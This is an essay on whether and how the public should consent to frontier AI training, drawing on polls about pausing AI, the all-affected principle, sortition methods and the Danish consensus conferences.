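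The Sámi had no formal power to stop the flight. But in March 2021 an independent advisory committee set up by Harvard recommended that the researchers wait until they had consulted people in Sweden. The researchers agreed, and the Swedish company that was to launch the balloon withdrew. The flight never took place, and Harvard announced the end of the project in 2024.

SCoPEx is the closest of the three to AI. The equipment test would have had almost no effect on the people under the balloon, and the risk they objected to would have fallen on the whole planet if governments ever used the technology. The Sámi got a hearing because the launch site was on their land, while a country with just as much to lose from a change in rainfall had no similar opportunity to object.

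### What AI lacks

The effects of frontier AI aren't confined to one area. The sea keeps the mice on Nantucket, and Canada's waste will stay roughly where engineers put it, but a model trained in Texas can affect people in Kenya on the day of its release, or earlier if something goes wrong inside the company.

Without a boundary, refusing also doesn't protect the people who refuse. If Ignace had said no, it would not have got the waste. A country can ban the sale of a frontier model but will still be exposed to a cyberattack or an epidemic that somebody used the model to cause. No body has a recognised right to answer for everyone affected, as a town council or a First Nation can for its members. Each of the three projects also had a single team or organisation behind it, whereas if the public turned down one AI company, a competitor could train a similar model.

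Data centres, where the training happens, do have a physical location, and people have begun to use the power that gives them. Seattle passed a one-year moratorium on large data centres in June 2026. Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash* (2026) describes the buildings as a stand-in for broader anger about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of Americans oppose new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points since the spring, and that New York and Texas have paused permits for large ones.

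This is real power to refuse, but it isn't well suited to deciding whether the model should be built. A city can keep out the noise and protect its electricity supply, but the company can train the same model somewhere else. People who would accept the model but dislike the building have to vote the same way as people who think the model could kill them.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In a statement published in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would remain until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the project had "strong public buy-in". The requirement for public buy-in makes this close to a consent rule.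 The statement's website has since listed more than 71,000 signatures.

The statement would reverse the current burden of proof, under which a company may go ahead unless someone stops it. Under the proposed rule, nobody could go ahead until the public agreed. Because the statement requires agreement from both scientists and the public, scientists could not approve the technology on the public's behalf, and the public could not overrule scientists who thought it unsafe.

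The statement's weak point is the phrase "strong public buy-in", which leaves open which public, how large a majority, and who would measure it. A poll, a referendum and a UN vote could each give a different result. "Buy-in" could also mean only that people believe the project is acceptable, which a good advertising campaign might achieve without anyone having a chance to refuse. And the ban covers superintelligence, but companies train one model at a time and may not know beforehand which model will be superintelligent.

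By any ordinary reading, though, the condition isn't met in the United States. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems.

### What Americans say about a pause

Lovely writes that nobody voted for the race to build AI that could replace human workers, "nor would they if given the chance". American polls only partly support this, because the answers depend heavily on which choices the pollster offers.

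When people are asked only whether they are for or against a pause, about two-thirds are in favour. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% supported one in the summer of 2025, 16% were opposed and the rest were unsure. The question described a "temporary" pause, proposed by "some experts", on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. Both phrases probably made it easier to say yes. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. But the bill combined a pause on advanced AI, until a new regulator had set rules, with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so we can't tell which part people liked.

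Fewer people support stopping AI development when they can choose to slow it instead. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for the pace of development. 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% wanted to slow down. A poll from the same month, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

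Responses can also depend on the alternative to a pause that a question offers. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), pollsters asked whether companies should pause or keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations. Nearly 55% of supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement wanted them to continue, and 27% wanted a pause. A month earlier, 63% of Republicans had supported the Sanders and Casar bill. The two groups aren't the same, but the gap is large enough that the questions' wording probably explains some of it.

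Safety standards are more popular than a pause, and support for them holds up better when the question mentions a cost. Austin's 86% figure for independent standards comes from the Quinnipiac poll, which asked about requiring them "even if it slows down AI development". Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that in June 2026, 80% of respondents would let the federal government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk". That wording assumes someone has already found the risk, which is often the hard part. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters chose mandatory standards over every alternative offered.

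Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter regulation, even when the question said the United States might lose its lead as a result. Politicians often reply that voters would change their minds if they thought about China, and this survey asked them to weigh that risk. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 69% of people in the Quinnipiac poll thought it important to stay ahead of China, but the results don't show how they ranked this against safety.

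So most Americans would attach conditions to AI development, and a smaller but still large share would stop it until the conditions were met. These polls are useful evidence about public buy-in, but they fall well short of consent or refusal. The pollsters asked about AI in general, not about a particular training run, most people answered within minutes and had no chance to question anyone, and no company had to act on the result.

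### "Who elected you?"

In a November 2025 interview on CBS's *60 Minutes*, Dario Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a handful of companies and people were making the decisions about AI (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). The interviewer, Anderson Cooper, then asked who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," he replied (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). A year later, Bolt (2026) used the exchange in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, an article for the conservative site Townhall.

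Nobody elected Amodei, but nobody elects the head of a car company either, so that answer is damaging only if he is making decisions that should require public authority. By his own account he is making such decisions, and the remedy he proposed was regulation, which means that representatives would decide.

Lovely has collected Amodei's later statements about democratic control. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". That month he told CBS he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, but that it "would be the work of years". He also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027. If both estimates are right, joint governance would begin after companies had built the technology. Lovely is right that none of this lets the public decide whether to build it. But Amodei did not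 rule that out, and he has supported laws that would let a government block a release.

### Three arguments against asking

People who use AI products have agreed to use a model that already exists, and it doesn't follow that they have agreed to the training of a more dangerous one. Some people think this use shows that the public has already consented. Large numbers of people have chosen to use chatbots and many pay for them, which is better evidence of what they value than a poll. But people who never use AI will be exposed to the same accidents as those who do, and avoiding chatbots would make almost no difference to the risk for either group.

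David Hume made a similar point in 1748, in *Of the Original Contract*, about the theory that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. The fact that he stays aboard is very little evidence that he agreed to the voyage.

Another argument against asking the public whether to build a system is that earlier inventions, such as the printing press and the internet, went ahead without public approval. If asked, people might have rejected things that later generations were glad to have. This is a serious worry, since people can imagine the harms of a new technology more easily than its uses.

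But people have voted on technologies. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. In 2005 Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. Residents have also had a say over research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic engineering experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of lay residents to study them. The board recommended letting the work go ahead with extra safeguards, which the city wrote into law in 1977. The halt set the scientists back some months, a smaller loss than Austria's unused power station.

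The best objection comes from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that broad public participation in AI decisions mostly duplicates institutions that democracies already have, and that it takes a lot of time and money, which leads to injustices of its own. He would rather make the agencies and officials who already make and carry out collective decisions more democratic. Many Americans seem to agree, at least about who should be in charge. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, respondents' top choices were scientific organisations and government regulators, with AI companies fourth.

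Himmelreich is right that a legislature has a better claim to authorise a risk than a company with a good online survey. A consultation is no substitute for a law, and a company shouldn't present it as one. But his argument assumes that existing institutions will make the decision. Austin points out that the White House's September 2026 agreement with AI companies was voluntary and that neither Congress nor the public voted on it. The companies are also setting up their own standards body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, but it would not answer to a federal regulator as the stockbrokers' body does. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

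If Congress started to license training runs, Himmelreich's argument would be much stronger for Americans, but not for people in other countries. Their governments can negotiate with Washington or regulate AI products at home, but they can't stop a training run in Texas.

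## Deciding who is affected and who takes part

The best-known rule for deciding who should have a say is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Fung and Gray (2024) trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl, who gave the principle its modern form, thought it was probably the best general rule anyone would find. But he also recalled a Latin American friend who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

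Countries mostly use a different rule, the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to the people who have to obey the laws. This rule doesn't help much here, because an AI company doesn't make laws and nobody has to obey a model. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious problems with the rule even when it is applied to governments, and suggest treating it as one part of the all-affected principle.

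### Why nobody can fix the group in advance

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out that who is affected by a decision often depends on its outcome. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) gives the example of a choice between two options, one that would affect only A and one that would affect only B. If only the people actually affected may vote, we can't tell whether that means A or B until the vote is over. An earlier vote on who gets to vote doesn't help, because someone would have to decide who takes part in that one.

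Goodin's answer was to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. But a company or government can always spend its money on something else, so almost anyone could gain or lose from almost any decision. Goodin accepted this and concluded that ideally almost everyone on Earth would have a vote on almost every decision. He knew this was impractical and wanted institutions that came as close to it as possible.

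Lagerspetz replies that people wanted to use the principle to decide whom to include, and Goodin's version sets no limit. A national vote isn't necessarily the next best thing if a world vote is impossible. Including too many people can also be unfair. Suppose a decision affects 1,000 people, but a million others can vote on it. Goodin thought this would do no harm, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz doubts that they would, since people often vote out of prejudice or a wish to control their neighbours. Even random votes wouldn't cancel exactly. With a million of them, the typical gap between the two sides is about 1,000 votes, so the 1,000 affected people would lose about one time in six even if they all voted the same way.

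Goodin's problem is especially bad for a frontier model. Some translators may lose their jobs if a company trains the model, while some patients may miss out on a drug it would have helped to find if the company doesn't train it. Nobody can name these people beforehand. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers of older AI systems usually knew the task and the likely users from the start. The developer of an algorithm for child welfare cases, for example, could invite social workers, parents and officials. A general-purpose model has no predefined list of uses. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) adds that as AI systems grow, so does the number of people they affect only indirectly.

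It is easier to work out who is affected by a particular decision than by the model as a whole. Fung and Gray describe a version of the all-affected principle that gives people influence in proportion to how much a decision affects them. The site of a data centre affects its neighbours most, and the choice of training data most affects the people who wrote or recorded it. The risk of a catastrophe falls on everyone, so the general public should have the main say on whether to take it.

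### Who answers an open call

The cheapest way to find participants is to invite anyone who is interested. This formally excludes nobody, but the people who respond are rarely typical of the public, as the open meetings of the GM Nation? debate showed.

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) studied three open government consultations on AI. Australia asked in 2023 how to support responsible AI, received 510 submissions and published 447 of them. In 2024 the United States asked about AI models that anyone can download and received 326 comments. Colombia asked about its national AI plan the same year and heard from 73 people. That is roughly one response for every 50,000 Australians, every 700,000 Colombians and every million Americans.

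| Who responded | Australia | United States | Colombia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | 161 | 241 | 1 |
| Companies and trade associations | 136 | 39 | 18 |
| Universities and research organisations | 66 | 25 | 42 |
| Nonprofits and civil society | 65 | 17 | 3 |
| Government | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| Other | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 447 | 326 | 73 |

The Colombian figures aren't fully comparable, because the form asked people which sector they worked in. But more than half of the respondents came from universities, and nearly 80% claimed expertise in education, research or innovation. In the United States, individuals submitted almost three-quarters of the comments, but Aaronson and Moreno think most of them were insiders with a stake in the argument over open models.

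The way the governments ran the consultations made this worse. The American notice had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Colombia gave people nine days to respond and published its final plan six days after that. Australia did better. It allowed two months for submissions and held an online town hall that 345 people attended. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that Australians may also have been more willing to respond because the Robodebt scandal was in the news. In that scandal, the government had used an automated system to demand welfare repayments that people didn't owe.

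An open call is a good way to collect arguments and facts, because one well-informed submission can reveal a problem everyone else missed. But the number of submissions on each side is a poor measure of what the public thinks.

### How a balanced lottery works

Choosing participants by lottery, known as sortition, reduces the problem of people selecting themselves. It can't remove it, because organisers can't force anyone to take part. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, report that typically only 2 to 5% of the people invited agree. Organisers therefore work in stages:

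1. They decide how many members the panel will have and set quotas for features such as age, sex, region and education, so that it will resemble the population.
2. They send invitations to thousands of people chosen at random.
3. The people who accept form a pool of volunteers and give their details.
4. A computer draws the panel from the pool at random, within the quotas.

Suppose the organisers want a panel of 100 in a country where a third of adults have degrees. They invite 10,000 people, and 6% of the graduates accept but only 1.5% of everyone else. The pool then has 200 graduates and 100 other people, so a simple draw would produce a panel with twice as many graduates as non-graduates. With a quota of 33 graduates and 67 others, a graduate in the pool has about a 1 in 6 chance of a seat, while a non-graduate has about a 2 in 3 chance. These unequal odds offset the graduates' greater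 willingness to volunteer, so everyone invited has about a 1% chance of ending up on the panel.

Real panels have quotas for several features at once, which makes the draw much harder. Older programs looked for any panel that met all the quotas, and some volunteers had almost no chance of being selected. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) tested a fairer method on data from ten real panels. In the largest pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%. The older program gave at least one of them a chance of 0.03% or less, while the new method gave everyone at least 2.6%.

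Quotas can also miss combinations of features. A panel can have the right number of women and the right number of young people but no young women. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) proposes giving every panel that meets the quotas the same chance of being chosen. This is equivalent to drawing panels at random until one meets the quotas, but that would take far too long, so the program uses shortcuts. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems, and its panels tended to include a wider range of combinations.

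A selection program can't correct for traits the organisers didn't measure. People who volunteer to spend several weekends discussing AI may be more interested in it, or more worried about it, than others of the same age and education. Organisers can reduce this bias by asking volunteers about their views and setting quotas for those views as well. Climate Assembly UK did this in 2020 with people's concern about climate change.

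### How many seats a panel needs

If a group makes up a share p of the population, a purely random panel of n people has a (1 − p)^n chance of including no one from that group. A panel of 14, about the size of a Danish consensus conference, has a 23% chance (0.9^14) of missing a 10% minority and a 49% chance of missing a 5% minority. With 100 members, the chance of missing the 5% minority falls to 0.6%.

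A random panel needs 29 members to have a 95% chance of including at least one person from a 10% minority. It needs 59 for a 5% minority and 299 for a 1% minority. The formula doesn't include population size, so a panel drawn from the whole world can be the same size as one drawn from Denmark if the minority makes up the same share of both populations.

One panel member from a minority is often too few, because people in a minority disagree with one another. If a minority makes up 5% of the population, a random panel of 14 has only a 15% chance of including two or more of its members, compared with 96% for a panel of 100.

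The organisers of a small panel shouldn't leave the presence of an important minority to chance. They can reserve a seat for one, but a panel of 14 will soon run out of seats if they do this for many groups. The person in a reserved seat may also feel obliged to speak for the whole group, although the group didn't choose them. In a panel of 100, a quota can give a 5% minority five seats without reducing other groups' proportional share.

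Even a large random panel is likely to miss very small groups. About 210,000 people in New Zealand speak Māori, so a panel of 100 people drawn at random from around the world would have about a 1 in 400 chance of including one of them. A developer that wants to hear from Māori speakers will have to ask them directly.

### Recruiting people with a particular stake

Organisers can approach workers through a union and authors through a writers' association. Speakers of a small language may have a broadcaster or language council that organisers can contact. The neighbours of a planned data centre are easy to find by address, so organisers could choose participants from among them by lottery.

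Such groups can raise problems that outsiders would not think of. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) describes a small, informal discussion with teachers in Kolkata who used ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The researchers expected the teachers to object to examples that were too Western, but the teachers said those were fine. One was more worried that if ChatGPT gave teachers across the country similar questions, students would learn to predict them.

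The organiser decides whom to approach, and may choose people who are easy to reach or likely to agree. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, looked at 37 AI projects that involved outsiders and found that the projects mostly recruited the system's users or the people who produced and labelled its data. The projects' researchers usually made the first approach. Some projects left out people whom the system would affect less directly. For example, one team building a tool for healthcare workers did not recruit patients.

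An affected group's interests can conflict with other people's. Translators might oppose a model that would help refugees talk to doctors, and people near a data centre might accept a dangerous model in return for jobs. These groups should have a strong say over their own work or neighbourhood, but no special right to accept a global risk for everyone else. On that question, they could give evidence to a panel chosen by lottery.

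### Two groups that had a say early

In the early 1970s, Norwegian employers were bringing computers into factories to plan and control production. The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union started a project with researchers, including the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, so its members could study the new systems and decide what they wanted from them. Local technology agreements followed, and in 1975 the national organisations of unions and employers signed one covering much of the country. Employers had to tell workers about planned computer systems early and in plain language, and workers could elect "data stewards" to represent them on technology.

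The agreements gave workers information and a place in the discussions but no general right of veto, so management could still go ahead if workers disagreed. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) write in *Participatory AI* that workers resisted change less because they had influence over it. That is plausible, but Scandinavian workers already had strong unions and legal protection, so it is hard to know how much the agreements themselves reduced resistance.

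Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted software to transcribe its decades of recordings of Māori speakers. According to the journalist Karen Hao, its leaders first asked elders and the wider community whether to build the software at all. The community agreed, and in 2018 about 2,500 people recorded themselves reading phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku kept control of the recordings and lets others use them only in ways that benefit Māori people.

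Both groups had something the builders needed. A factory couldn't run without its workers, and Te Hiku couldn't train its model without people's voices. A frontier developer can often get what it needs without asking. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, including 1,381 hours labelled as Māori. Te Hiku's staff asked where OpenAI had got the recordings and who had given it the right to use them.

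### Can this kind of participation scale?

A union or a language community is small compared with the public that a frontier model affects. In *Participation versus scale*, Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024) identify three conflicts between community participation and commercial AI. Companies develop AI centrally, while communities are spread out. Companies want a public they can count, but communities decide for themselves who belongs to them. Companies also tend to value people's input for its usefulness, whereas communities may value having a say for its own sake. Young and colleagues don't think these conflicts are permanent, and they argue that participation needs investment similar to what companies put into making AI work at a large scale.

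Suresh and colleagues are more pessimistic about general-purpose models. They argue that these models have a "participatory ceiling", because a few companies control them and have little reason to share that control, and because a model meant for everyone can't be tailored to any one community's knowledge. A teacher can say a lot about an AI tutor in their own classroom, but much less about whether AI in general should be more "respectful". Elmqvist and colleagues also say that no community-based process can realistically overcome the cost and scale of training such models.

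Suresh and colleagues would therefore let people in a particular field control an added layer between the general model and its uses. For a system that transcribes medical appointments, patient groups could pool recordings of different accents and dialects and test for errors that might harm their members. Each hospital and its patients could then use this work to decide whether to adopt the system. Moats and Ganguly would go further and build smaller models for specific communities, who might also decide they don't need AI at all. There is some evidence that this can work beyond a single community. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a project that built translation systems for more than 30 African languages with help from people who had no formal training in the field.

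These are good replies to the question of how to involve people in AI products, but they don't help much with a frontier training run, because the layer Suresh and colleagues propose sits on top of a general model that a company has already trained. A hospital can turn down the transcription system, but that won't stop the developer from training the next model. Groups could have more influence over training if they acted together to control something the developer needs. For example, Suresh and colleagues suggest that news organisations and journalists could license their work jointly instead of each suing the developer alone.

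A panel chosen by lottery doesn't have the same problem of scale, since it doesn't have to grow with the population. It is better suited to deciding whether to take a risk that everyone shares, although its members will know less about hospitals than a nurse does, or about the Māori language than someone who speaks it.

### People abroad and future people

A panel of 100 people representing the world in proportion to population would have about four Americans and 18 Indians. No worldwide address list exists to draw them from, but organisers can recruit without one. In 2021 the Global Assembly, a citizens' assembly on climate change, chose 100 places by a lottery weighted by population, and local organisers then recruited people nearby. Getting the US government or an American company to accept a refusal from such a panel seems much harder. Fung and Gray describe a weaker form of influence,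 in which decision-makers have to examine how their choices affect outsiders without giving them a vote. A developer could do this for people abroad before every training run, but it would still judge its own findings.

Future people can't take part. Lagerspetz argues that the all-affected principle therefore doesn't cover them. On this view, appointing someone to speak for them may improve a decision but isn't participation, because they can't choose or dismiss their representative. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we can't affect people who will live several generations from now, so leaving them out doesn't violate the principle. Even if that is right, a developer that risks a catastrophe also risks there being no people by then.

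Some organisers ask participants to speak as people living in the future. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba asked some residents to discuss its plans as if they were living there in 2060. These residents put more weight on long-term needs than those who spoke as themselves. A panel consulted about a training run could do the same, although its members would have to guess what people in 2060 would want.

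## Running a small lay panel: the Danish consensus conferences

In 1987, Denmark began holding consensus conferences, in which a panel of lay people judges a new technology. By 2005, organisers in 15 other countries had copied the method. Each panel has only about 12 to 16 members, but they study the subject for days and choose many of the experts they hear from, so politicians get the considered judgment of people with no professional stake in the answer.

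### A board that worked for Parliament

The Danes built their method from two American ones. In 1972 Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment to study the consequences of new technologies. Its staff consulted experts, companies, unions and campaign groups, but not ordinary citizens. In 1977 American medical authorities began holding "consensus development conferences", in which a panel of experts heard evidence about a treatment and agreed on a verdict. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks 2005) describes how the Danes kept the conference but put lay people at its centre.

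The Danish parliament set up the Danish Board of Technology in 1986, when people were arguing about biotechnology and computers. The Board had to follow new technologies, assess their consequences and tell politicians and the public what it found. It sent Parliament a report every year and dealt mainly with its research committee, but the Board chose its own subjects. Unions, employers and local councils nominated some of its governors. Its director, Lars Klüver, says in PACITA's *TA Practices in Europe*, a study of technology assessment offices, that the Board could contact members of parliament directly, while other government bodies had to go through a minister.

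The Board could have followed the American office and consulted only organised groups. *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010), Richard Sclove's report for the Wilson Center, an American research institute, imagines what those groups would have told a committee on air conditioning, private cars and suburbs without pavements. The consumer group would have asked about price and safety, the union about jobs, and the environmentalists about pollution. Probably none of them would have pointed out that neighbours might stop talking to one another. The example is hypothetical, and Sclove has long advocated lay panels, but it explains why the Danes kept people from interest groups off the panel and let them appear only as witnesses or advisers.

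### One conference from start to finish

In May 2003 the Board held a conference on how to put a value on the environment. The sociologist Anders Blok sat in the audience and later analysed the documents, so we know more about how this panel worked than we do about most.

Every year the Board asked politicians, organisations, companies and the public to suggest subjects. According to Participedia's *The Danish Board of Technology Foundation* (2010), the governors cut well over 100 suggestions to 20, the staff wrote two pages on each, and the governors then picked six or seven. For 2002 they had 172 suggestions and chose six, including the value of the environment.

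The conference was about environmental economics, which puts a price on things like clean air so that officials can compare the benefits of protecting them with the costs. The subject was already politically contested. The centre-right government that took office in 2001 had promised "more environment for money" and cut environmental spending. It had also created an institute to do these calculations and appointed as its head Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician well known for disputing environmentalists' claims.

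*Experts on public trial* (Blok, 2007) describes how the Board prepared a consensus conference. The Board appointed a planning committee of about six to eight experts, who were supposed to keep the project balanced. It usually also hired a science journalist to write an introduction to the subject, which the committee had to approve. Meanwhile, the staff recruited 14 to 16 lay volunteers of different ages and backgrounds, looking for people who cared about the subject but were not politically active on it.

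The panel met for two preparatory weekends. The members read the briefing, got to know one another and wrote the questions they wanted the conference to answer. They then chose experts from the planning committee's list. This is the main difference from an ordinary hearing, in which officials decide what to ask and whom to invite. Andersen and Jæger (1999), in *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences*, say that the citizens set the agenda.

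In 2003 the panel heard from 19 experts. Nine were economists, seven of whom specialised in the environment. The others included natural scientists, political scientists, a sociologist, and people from a nature conservation group and Denmark's Council of Ethics.

The conference lasted four days and was open to the public. In the usual timetable, the experts first answered the panel's questions in short talks, and the panel then cross-examined them. Afterward the members withdrew to write their report. On the last day they read it aloud, and the experts could correct factual mistakes but not change the conclusions.

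One of the most revealing arguments in 2003 was over the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a future cost for every year until it happens. At 3%, damage worth a million kroner in 100 years counts as only about 52,000 kroner today (1,000,000 / 1.03^100). The sociologist proposed a rate of zero, at which it would count as the full million. This would have undermined much of the economists' method, and when they had to defend that method, it became clear that they disagreed among themselves about the right rate.

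In its report, the panel accepted environmental economics as a practical tool, on several conditions. Economists should always state how uncertain their results were and should work with experts from other fields, such as sociology and medicine. Politicians, not economists, should set the goals. The panel, which summed up its view as "money isn't everything", also complained that surveys asking how much people would pay for nature treat them as consumers and not as citizens.

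The Board always sent its reports to Parliament and tried to arrange meetings with the relevant committees. But in 2003 the parliamentary group on environmental policy didn't discuss the report. The project's coordinator told Blok that this was disappointing and unusual. Blok thinks it happened because the government had already committed itself to environmental economics, which left little for the panel to influence.

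### What Parliament did with the reports

The first conference, held in 1987 on gene technology in industry and agriculture, is the one people most often cite as a success. Afterwards, Parliament decided not to fund genetic engineering of animals in a national research programme. Klüver, who managed the project and so was hardly a neutral judge, told The Optimist Daily (2012) that "lay people don't really have a problem understanding what's going on". Still, if the panel had failed to understand the subject, there would probably have been no more conferences.

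It is much harder to tell whether the panel caused Parliament's decision. The decision came after the panel and dealt with the same subject. But Denmark was already in the middle of a national debate about biotechnology, and in 1986 it had passed one of the world's first laws on genetic engineering. An opposition majority in Parliament was also regularly forcing environmental measures on a reluctant government. To credit the panel, we would want evidence that members had planned to fund the animal research until they read its report, or that they cited the report when they dropped the funding. Without such evidence, it is at least as likely that the panel gave members another reason to do what many of them already wanted.

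In a second example, from Participedia, one panel strongly objected to employers requiring blood tests from job applicants. Parliament then discussed the subject and banned the practice in 1992, "partly due to the consensus conference".

Two examples don't show how often this happened. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, studied the conferences as a whole. He sent a questionnaire to members of parliament, interviewed some of them at length, and used a representative poll to measure public awareness of the conferences. Participedia reports figures from a European study of the same question, which appears to be his. About 75% of members knew of the conferences, and about half of those had attended one. But only 13% of those who knew of them, or about 10% of all members, thought they sometimes led to debates, laws or other initiatives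 in Parliament.

The conferences were well known among politicians, but the politicians thought they rarely made a difference. They may have underestimated the effect, since people often forget where they first heard an idea, or overestimated it out of politeness towards a body that Parliament had set up. Joss concluded that participation should help elected institutions assess technology, not replace them, and that it is more likely to work in a country with a strong civil society.

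Foreign admirers made much larger claims. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote in 2007 that the Danish parliament routinely discussed the conferences' findings and that these had directly influenced its decisions. Horst and Irwin (2010), in *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, quote this and reply that it is very hard to find recommendations that went directly into policy. One reason was that some reports reached Parliament years before it took up the subject, and others a few months after it had decided.

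Horst and Irwin nevertheless think it is a mistake to judge the conferences only by their effect on laws. In their view, the conferences also kept alive a Danish ideal of settling things through open debate among equals. The Board wanted to inform the public as well as Parliament, and it paid for local debates after some of its projects. It could not afford to reach most citizens directly, though, so it relied on journalists. These benefits are real but hard to measure, and they don't help much in judging whether a panel can change a decision.

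### Copying the format abroad

Other countries took up the conferences mainly to deal with arguments about biotechnology. Seifert (2006) calculates in *Local steps in an international career* that 58% of the conferences outside Denmark were on that subject, compared with about 22% of those in Denmark. Most of the countries that held them had already been through a fight over biotechnology or had a public particularly sensitive about it. Seifert suggests that the authorities saw public opinion as an obstacle to policies they had already chosen.

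Britain held its first conference in November 1994, on plant biotechnology. The Science Museum organised it, and a research council that also funded biotechnology paid for it. The Open University's *Consensus conferences* says that the 16 panel members included a road sweeper, an airline pilot, a sixth-form student and a retired engineer. In *Real-World Examples*, a panel member recalls that some reporters suspected "an industry public relations exercise", and that some of the opposing experts nearly came to blows under questioning. The panel gave plant biotechnology qualified support. But Parliament had not asked for the report and had no duty to respond to it, and within five years Britain was in a bitter row over GM food.

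The first American conference took place near Boston in April 1997, less than two years after Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment. Fifteen local people discussed telecommunications and the future of democracy. The political scientist David Guston interviewed people involved for *Evaluating the First U.S. Consensus Conference* (1999), and they broadly agreed that the panel had no effect on policy, although participants learned from it.

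In 2008 American universities tried a larger version, the National Citizens' Technology Forum, on using nanotechnology and other techniques to enhance human abilities. Its 74 participants, at six sites, met in person at the beginning and end. In between they held nine two-hour online sessions, where they could question experts and talk to people at the other sites. According to Sclove, the forum cost about $500,000, or $6,700 per person, while a typical European conference cost $18,000 per person. The organisers thus showed that the method could work across a large country for a reasonable price. But Congress still had no office to receive the results. A 2001 bill to restore funding for the old office had 87 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives but died without a hearing.

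The simplest explanation for the weak effects abroad is that there was no one to receive the report. In *Partizipative Verfahren der Technikfolgen-Abschätzung und parlamentarische Politikberatung*, a study of lay panels written for the German parliament's technology assessment office, Hennen, Petermann and Scherz (2004) concluded that the results can't formally bind politicians. A panel therefore depends on public attention, which it usually gets from a visible connection to the legislature or the government. The Netherlands and Switzerland had permanent institutions that could provide this connection and that held conferences repeatedly. Britain and the United States mostly held single events, so politicians never got used to them.

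But a connection to parliament isn't enough. The French parliament's technology office held a conference on GM crops and food in 1998, a month after a Swiss one on electricity. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares the two and finds that how democratic they were depended heavily on how the organisers defined the issue at the start.

Horst and Irwin offer a cultural explanation, tracing the Danish respect for lay opinion to N.F.S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest, poet and politician who thought that farmers understood the practical life of the community better than scholars did. Danes could therefore see 14 ordinary people as speaking for the common good, which people in other countries might not. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, and the advantage it explains may have been fairly small. Denmark's own record is modest, and Seifert quotes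 the social scientist Steve Rayner's complaint that organisers or sympathetic colleagues carry out nearly all evaluations of such exercises.

### Who controls what the panel thinks?

Critics say the lay panel looks independent but depends on experts from the beginning. Experts sit on the planning committee, approve the briefing and propose the witnesses. In 2003 the briefing opened on the assumption that environmental economics would become more influential. Blok thinks this assumption helped to produce the "yes, but" by making an outright rejection seem unrealistic, though he doesn't accuse the Board of bias. The expert panel also included no self-described ecological economists, whose school rejects many of the standard assumptions. We can't know whether such a witness would have changed the report.

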